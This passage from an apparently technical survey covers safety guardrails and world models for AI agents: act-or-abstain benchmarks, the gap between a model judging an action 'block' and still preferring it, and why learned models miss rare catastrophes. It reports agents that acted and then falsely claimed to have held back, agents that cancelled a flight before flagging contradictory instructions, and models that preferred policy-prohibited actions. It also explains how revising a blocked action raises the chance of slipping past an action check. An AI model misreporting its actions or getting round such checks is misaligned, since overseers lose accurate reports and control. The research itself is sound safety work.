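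An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly. Choosing at random scores at most 25% on average, and always acting scores zero. Always refusing also scores zero, so an agent that refuses everything can't look safe, whereas it could under HarnessAudit's adherence score. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and 13 models scored below 50%. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks where they should act but only 59% of those where they should hold back.

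In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only while working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output, so it didn't need a forecast to learn of the danger. The models were also no more likely to hold back when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained, the agent acted first and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs where the task involved changing something. In a travel task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A user who reads only the final message may believe that the agent stopped in time, so Liu and colleagues checked the record of tool calls as well as what the agent said.

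### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

An agent may choose a wrong action because it doesn't recognize that the action is wrong, or it may recognize this and choose the action anyway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, showed the second pattern in three models whose internal workings can be inspected. They presented the same situation in two ways, once asking whether to allow or block an action, and once offering a choice of next actions. In 60 test cases, the action was technically possible but a stated policy prohibited it.

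| Model | Judged "block" but preferred the action, of 60 cases |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 |

The researchers then examined the models' activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise unsafe cases from activations during the judgment task. The classifier also worked, though imperfectly, on activations from when the models chose an action, so the information about safety was still present at that point.

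Next they altered the activations directly. A change that reliably pushed the model's judgment towards "block" had only 1% to 4% as much effect on its choice of action as a change designed to influence that choice. The calculations that produce the judgment apparently have little effect on the action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a few similar cases in a simple grid world, where a model correctly stated that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

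The counts in the table come from the probabilities that the models assigned to possible actions rather than from actions that agents took, and the policies are artificial. Gemma's preference for the prohibited action in all 60 cases may also mean that it strongly favours the obvious tool for a task regardless of the policy. The most useful finding for guardrails is that an explicit "block" verdict in the prompt strongly shifted the choice in all three models. An outside verdict can therefore influence an agent more than the internal state behind its own judgment does, although a guard that can refuse to execute the action doesn't depend on this influence.

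### How this fits with the positive results

SafePred reports better compliance and more completed tasks. With DreamGuard, more unsafe cases ended safely, with little loss of harmless work. Zhao and colleagues' results agree with these in one respect. Both systems use forecasts that can block actions, and such forecasts improved adherence for all four models in Zhao and colleagues' office tasks.

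The blocking condition did not reproduce SafePred's improvement in task completion. In the office tasks, completion fell for three models and stayed level for the fourth. The condition closely resembles SafePred, with the same kind of forecast and, at least in the recorded household case, the same threshold of 0.7, so SafePred's gains may have depended on its benchmarks.

Unlike the systems in this study, DreamGuard and JANUS use a risk judge trained to work with predictions. Both did worse without predictions, and JANUS did better with a summary of what actually happened next than with predictions. In the sandbox experiment, by contrast, real outcomes helped only one of three general-purpose models. Training could explain the difference, but so could the tasks, since JANUS had to judge runs, while the sandbox agents had to stay safe as they finished their work. Zhao and colleagues didn't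 test either system. Inverting the forecasts given to a trained judge would directly test how much it relies on them.

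## Where learned models miss rare catastrophes

An agent often gets no warning of a disaster because its model fails to predict it, though an agent can also ignore a correct warning. How easily the model misses a disaster depends on what people supply for each design, what the system learns, and what anyone has proved about the result.

| Design | People supply | The system learns | Proven guarantee | Main assumptions |
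|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | a safety rule and a coarse model | nothing | the agent never breaks the rule | the coarse model allows everything that can really happen |
| Approximate model-based shield | labels for violations | a world model, costs and a backup policy | an approved action probably keeps the risk below a set limit | the world model is almost exact in every state |
| RECREG | labels for violations and a risk budget | the risk of each action and a backup policy | the risk of a whole run stays within the budget | the risk estimates are right, and the backup policy is safe enough from the start |
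| Classifier of human vetoes | a person's decisions | which actions to block | none | – |
| Safety critic with a practice phase | a setting where failure is tolerable | the chance of a later failure | the policy stays within its risk limit | the critic is exact, practice covered every later situation, and no dangerous action has a risk below the limit |
| SafeDreamer | a cost signal and a limit | a world model that predicts costs | none for the real environment | – |
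| Calibrated camera-based filter | labelled images and recorded hazards | a world model, a safety value and a backup policy | a limit on the share of hazards it misses | new hazards resemble the recorded ones |
| Bayesian guardrail | theories with starting weights | how plausible each theory is | the true risk of a permitted action is probably below the limit | one of the theories is true, and the cut-off is low enough to keep it |
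| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | world models with starting weights, and a mentor | how plausible each world model is, and what the mentor would do | the agent probably never causes an unprecedented event by its own choice | the true world model is among the candidates |
| SafePred | written safety rules | nothing new, since a language model supplies general knowledge | none | – |
| DreamGuard | labelled runs | a world model and two harm predictors | a limit on false alarms but not on misses | new safe runs resemble the earlier ones |

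Every guarantee against harm in this table assumes that the hazard already appears in the coarse model, the training data, the recorded hazards or the list of theories.

Some designs miss disasters because they draw too few rollouts, limit only the average harm, or represent a safe and an unsafe situation with the same latent state. Four other causes can affect any design that relies on a learned model or harm predictor.

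### The data contain no example

The robot at the stairwell had recorded 2,000 steps on the landing, all on a dry floor. No method of fitting a model to those records would have shown what happens when the floor is wet.

Training data can lack any example of a rare catastrophe by chance alone. If an event happens once in a million steps on average, a million recorded steps have a 37% chance of containing no example of it. For two million steps, the amount of training in SafeDreamer's main comparison, the chance is still 14%.

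An agent's habits also leave gaps in its training data. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset can contain many observations of a scene but few examples of what happens after a particular action there. A robot could have photographed a staircase thousands of times without any record of driving over the edge. If the planner evaluates that action, the model has to extrapolate.

A planner can face unfamiliar situations because it selects actions unlike the recorded ones or because the environment changes, and the two cases need different remedies. Keeping the planner close to the recorded actions addresses only the first. It would not have helped on the wet landing, where the robot drove exactly as it always had.

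### One transition in a million

A recorded catastrophe may still have almost no influence on the model, because training minimises the average error over all transitions. Suppose that a dataset has a million transitions and one of them is a fall. The model's squared error is 0.01 on each ordinary transition and 1 on the fall, which it misses completely. The average is

$$\frac{999{,}999\times 0.01+1\times 1}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.01000099$$

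If the model predicted the fall perfectly, the average would be 0.00999999. The difference is 0.01% of the total, so the model could make up for missing the fall by predicting ordinary driving 0.01% better.

Squared error is also a problem when the same action can have different outcomes, because the prediction that minimizes it is their average. On a floor where one step in ten ends in a fall to the bottom of the stairs, the model predicts that the robot will end up a tenth of the way down, which matches neither outcome. A model that predicts probabilities avoids this, but underestimating a rare event barely raises its training loss. That loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the true probability of a fall is one in a million and the model predicts one in ten million, the average loss rises by only 0.0000014 per transition.

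A low average error is therefore poor evidence of safe planning. Wang and colleagues cite research in which more accurate one-step predictions did not reliably come with better control. They suggest looking for decision-critical errors, which change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are permissible or which plan is safest. A small error in the length of the corridor hardly matters by this standard, but the error on the wet landing does, because it changes a plan from forbidden to permitted. However, finding such errors requires a more reliable model for comparison.

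An engineer can also give rare transitions more weight. With a weight of 10,000, the fall in the example would make up half of the total error. But the model could memorise that single fall without learning what made the floor slippery. The weighting would also inflate the learned fall rate to about one in 100, which the engineer would have to correct before comparing it with a risk limit.

### The planner picks out the model's mistakes

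A model can be right on average about a set of plans but badly wrong about the one the agent chooses. Suppose there are 100 ways to cross the wet landing, each with a 0.10 probability of a fall, and the limit is 0.02. The model's estimate for each plan is the true probability plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04.

An estimate passes the limit only if its error is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens 2.3% of the time. For a single plan, that is a fairly good safeguard. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 plans passes is

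$$1-0.977^{100}\approx 0.90$$

| Plans compared | Typical lowest estimate | Chance that at least one plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.040 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 90% |

The plan that looks best out of 100 seems almost free of risk, but its true risk is still 0.10. A planner that discards plans over the limit and then ranks the rest by reward will usually end up on the landing, even if the corridor is available and perfectly safe.

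A model tends to make the same errors on similar plans, so 100 plans give the planner fewer than 100 separate chances to find an error. But SafeDreamer examines up to 3,000 action sequences per decision and samples each new round near the best sequences from the previous one, so it can concentrate its search where the model is too optimistic. Wang and colleagues add that a model whose confidence is right on average may still be overconfident about the plans a planner selects.

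One remedy is to have a second model check the chosen plan. If its errors were independent of the first model's, the dangerous plan would pass both about 2% of the time instead of 90%. If the planner could keep submitting plans until one passed both, the chance of a dangerous plan getting through would be about 5%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two models trained on the same dry-floor records will both rate the wet landing as safe.

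Letting an agent revise a blocked action can make a guardrail more likely to miss a harmful one, because each revision is another chance to pass. The action check in Claude Code missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. If an agent tried such an action in three different forms, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time.

Another remedy is to penalise plans the model is uncertain about. This depends on good uncertainty estimates, and Wang and colleagues cite work on learning from fixed recordings in which the estimates were so unreliable that they worsened performance.

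### Harm that nobody counted as a cost

A world model can correctly predict a harmful event without triggering a warning if that event is assigned no cost. SafeDojo bases its cost on contact with obstacles. If a robot arm avoided every obstacle but poured soup over a keyboard, the cost would be zero, even if the world model's video showed the spill.

Wang and colleagues distinguish hazards the designer left out from hazards the designer listed but the model underestimates. Better predictions can correct an underestimate, but they can't add a penalty that nobody specified. Without that penalty, a more accurate model may just help the agent carry out the harmful plan.

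Ordinary tests don't reveal the omission either, because they usually count the same harms as the agent. A benchmark for the robot arm would record the soup as a success.

Some of the designs in the table depend less on a complete list of harms. A person who vetoes actions can object to something nobody anticipated. SafePred's general rule that every action must serve the task may catch harmful off-task actions that no specific rule covers. The pessimistic agent doesn't need a definition of harm.

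### Plausible but false predictions

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks realistic but is wrong. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies where hallucinations arise. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation and arcade games, and could check its predictions against the simulators.

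They found failures at three stages:

- The encoder can misread the scene. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may keep the positions of the agent and the goal but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data.
- The dynamics model can ignore the action. It then predicts a plausible video that would look much the same whatever the agent did. To test for this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions between recordings and measured whether the prediction error rose.
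- A longer rollout can drift into the impossible. In *Pong*, for example, a ball that had left the field jumped back into play.

Ignoring the action is especially dangerous for lookahead, because every candidate plan then appears to have roughly the same consequences.

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no labels or further training. For one, the system turns the predicted latent state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved:

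$$u_r=\lVert \hat z-\text{encode}(\text{decode}(\hat z))\rVert$$

The other two measure how much the prediction changes while the model is still computing it, and how much it varies when the model starts from different random noise. Busy scenes raise all three numbers, so the researchers divided each by the amount of motion in the scene.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the actual rollout error. AUROC measures how often a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, and guessing scores 0.5. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for rollouts that had drifted from reality.

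These results are good, but a simple baseline came close. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for drifting rollouts, as high as the signals did, and 0.80 for ignored actions. On their own, two rough measures of data coverage don't strongly support Hansen and Wang's claim that hallucination is primarily a matter of coverage. The number of recorded frames per task scored only 0.53 and 0.60 for the same two failures, and a measure of distance from other examples scored 0.73 and 0.81. Coverage within a task may matter more than these measures can show.

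### What more data changed

The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18% less squared error in the images.

The researchers then collected 50 runs in each of ten new tasks, using different ways of choosing actions, and trained the model further. In one version, the system simulated several action sequences and carried out the one with the strongest warning signal, to gather data where the model was likely to be wrong. The table compares rollouts with a video that repeats the last frame. The task score measures the result of planning with the model, from 0 to 1.

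| Source of the new data | Rollouts compared with a still image | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Guided by the warning signal | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Trained expert policies | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| People playing | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All sources | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Most of the improvement in the rollouts came from simply having varied data. Random actions did nearly as well as targeted ones, making rollout errors around 30 times smaller. The encoder also had to learn from the new data. Retraining only the dynamics model on the random runs left the rollouts far worse than a still image, at −11.3 decibels.

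Targeted data had a clearer advantage in planning, at 0.325 against 0.228. The model trained on random actions scored lower than the one with no new data, although its rollouts were far better. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each task had only three episodes, but the results fit the earlier point that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions.

None of these measurements concern harm. A decibel score averages over whole images, so a model could leave out a small ball or a patch of water and still score well. Collecting data where the model is likely to fail is also much easier in a simulator than on a real stairwell, because the robot would have to go there.

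### MEND and the limits of plausibility

Collecting new data and retraining isn't always possible. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, leave the world model unchanged and train a separate network on real transitions. This network takes the current latent state and a predicted next one, and estimates the direction and distance the prediction would have to move to look like a real successor. The size of this correction is used to flag likely errors, and the places where it is largest show which areas of the image are probably wrong.

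In two simulated navigation tasks, the alarm reached an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.69. The correction reduced one-step prediction error by 6.4% and 3.0%. It improved almost every prediction, but only slightly, and the system had to repeat it at every step of a longer rollout. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether this helps a planner.

Such detectors are of limited use against missed disasters because their definition of hallucination covers only predictions that have almost no chance of coming true. On the wet landing, the forecast that the robot stays upright comes true in nine steps out of ten, so it isn't a hallucination, even though it leaves out the dangerous outcome. The MEND alarm also depends on errors looking unlike real states, but a robot standing safely on a landing looks real.

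Language models that forecast for software agents have a related weakness. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with known answers about small grid worlds, chess positions and recorded terminal sessions. GPT-5.5 got 25% of the grid-world questions about cause and effect wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 20% wrong. Many of these questions required predicting a future state. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 25% with it.

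In the terminal sessions, GPT-5.5 got only 0.9% of the questions about causes wrong. But when the session lacked the information needed and the right answer was "cannot determine", it was wrong 23% of the time. SafePred's Python example is a case of this kind, because nothing in the model's input shows which services need the old version. A guardrail should treat missing information as a reason to check before acting, but it can't do so if the model guesses instead of indicating that information is missing. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

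### How many trials a claim about rare harm needs

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials, each with a small failure probability $p$, falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, the true rate could therefore be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or almost six years at one minute per trial.

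*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash before it could be confident that the car is worth using. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 miles per hour would take nearly seven years to cover that distance.

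Here is what the rule implies for three tests of the designs in the table, with exact figures because the approximation is slightly too high for small tests:

| Test | Trials | Failures | Failure rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with an infrared camera, lifting the pan of wax | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| SafePred, tasks with possible delayed harm | 44 | 0 | 7% |
| DreamGuard, unsafe SafetyDrift runs (apparently 27) | 27 | 1 | 16% |

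SafePred's perfect record is compatible with one violation in every 15 tasks, which is about the agent's rate without any guardrail.

The rule also requires that the trials resemble later use, so even three million accident-free deliveries on a dry floor would not establish the accident rate on a wet floor.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Random testing mostly covers situations that the agent handles easily. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried to find the difficult ones with a learned failure predictor. The predictor uses the starting conditions of a run, such as the shape of a racetrack, to estimate the chance that the agent will fail.

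A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide examples for training a failure predictor. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing, and a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often. They also gave the predictor each version's stage of training, so it could account for later versions being more reliable.

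To find a failure, the system draws 10,000 starting poses at random, runs the agent from the one that the predictor rates as most dangerous, and repeats this until the agent falls. For the driving task, it draws 1,000 racetracks each time. The median results over five agents were:

| | Simulated driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
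| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

The median saving per agent was a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid, which reduces the time savings to factors of 27 and 61. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall once. That is more episodes than the agent was trained on, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have found no failures.

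Finding a failure doesn't reveal how common failures are. To estimate that, the researchers chose dangerous starting conditions more often than they naturally occur and then corrected for it. Each failure counts with the weight

$$W=\frac{\text{natural probability of the starting condition}}{\text{probability of choosing it in the test}}$$

Suppose sharp bends appear on 1% of tracks, but the tester uses them in half of 1,000 runs. Each crash on a sharp bend then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the car crashes 5 times on sharp bends and never elsewhere, the estimated crash rate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000, so random testing would produce only about one crash in 10,000 runs.

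With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 to estimate the crash rate in driving to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester sometimes tries each condition in which the agent can fail. An estimate from a small test can still be far off if the predictor overlooks a type of failure. In the example with bends, the 500 runs without a crash on other tracks can't rule out a 0.6% crash rate on those tracks, about sixty times the estimate for all tracks.

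The method also assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways similar to how the final version fails. That assumption worked in these two tasks. In *Road Runner*, however, the skilled agent found a way to die that the beginner's records had not prepared the Blocker for. A failure predictor trained on those records might have missed it too.

### Searching for errors in the world model

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the world model itself, searching for valid starting situations and actions from which the model's forecast goes badly wrong. Its search method, BasinLens, statistically estimates where errors are likely to be large and makes small changes to the worst cases found so far. Each change replaces one setting, such as a starting position, with another permitted value, so the result is always a situation that can occur.

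In a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, the researchers allowed each search 64 evaluations to find a severe error among 12,016 situations. BasinLens found one in 54.7% of 64 searches, a standard optimiser in 40.6% and random search in 10.9%. BasinLens's advantage over the standard optimiser could be due to chance, but both clearly beat random search.

A search for extreme results will also pick up flukes, as a planner does. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the selected cases with new random seeds and tested neighbouring situations. The errors remained high, and around the worst cases they were at least twice as large as in comparison regions. The method finds situations where a model fails but does not measure how often they arise in use, and a large prediction error is not necessarily dangerous.

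*PROWL* (2026) also trains the world model on the errors it finds. An adversarial policy learns to choose actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly, and the model keeps learning from the resulting recordings. According to the paper, success depends on balancing the search for failures against limits on how far the adversary's behaviour may stray.

### Which remedies address which causes

| Remedy | Addresses | Leaves |
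|---|---|---|
| More weight on rare transitions | recorded events that the average hides | events absent from the data, costs that nobody specified |
| Targeted data collection | absent events that the collector can reach and survive | hazards too dangerous to visit, costs that nobody specified |
| Detectors such as MEND | forecasts of impossible states | plausible forecasts that leave out a disaster |
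| Penalties for uncertainty, or acting on the worst plausible model | plans that look safe because of a model's error, unfamiliar situations | hazards that every model or theory omits |
| A second model to check the chosen plan | plans that look safe because of one model's error | gaps that both models share |
| Adversarial search in a simulator | failures that random tests are too short to find | hazards missing from the simulator, costs that nobody specified |
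| Human vetoes | harm that nobody had listed in advance | dangers that the person doesn't recognise in time |

Several of these remedies work better together. A search can find rare failures in a simulator, engineers can add them to the training data with extra weight, and a separate model can check the resulting plans. For the robot at the stairwell, this would probably work if the simulator let the search vary the floor's friction. The failure predictor would soon rank slippery floors as the most dangerous, and the robot's model would learn about them without a real fall. But the robot would also need a sensor that can detect a wet floor, and someone would have to think of including friction in the simulator.
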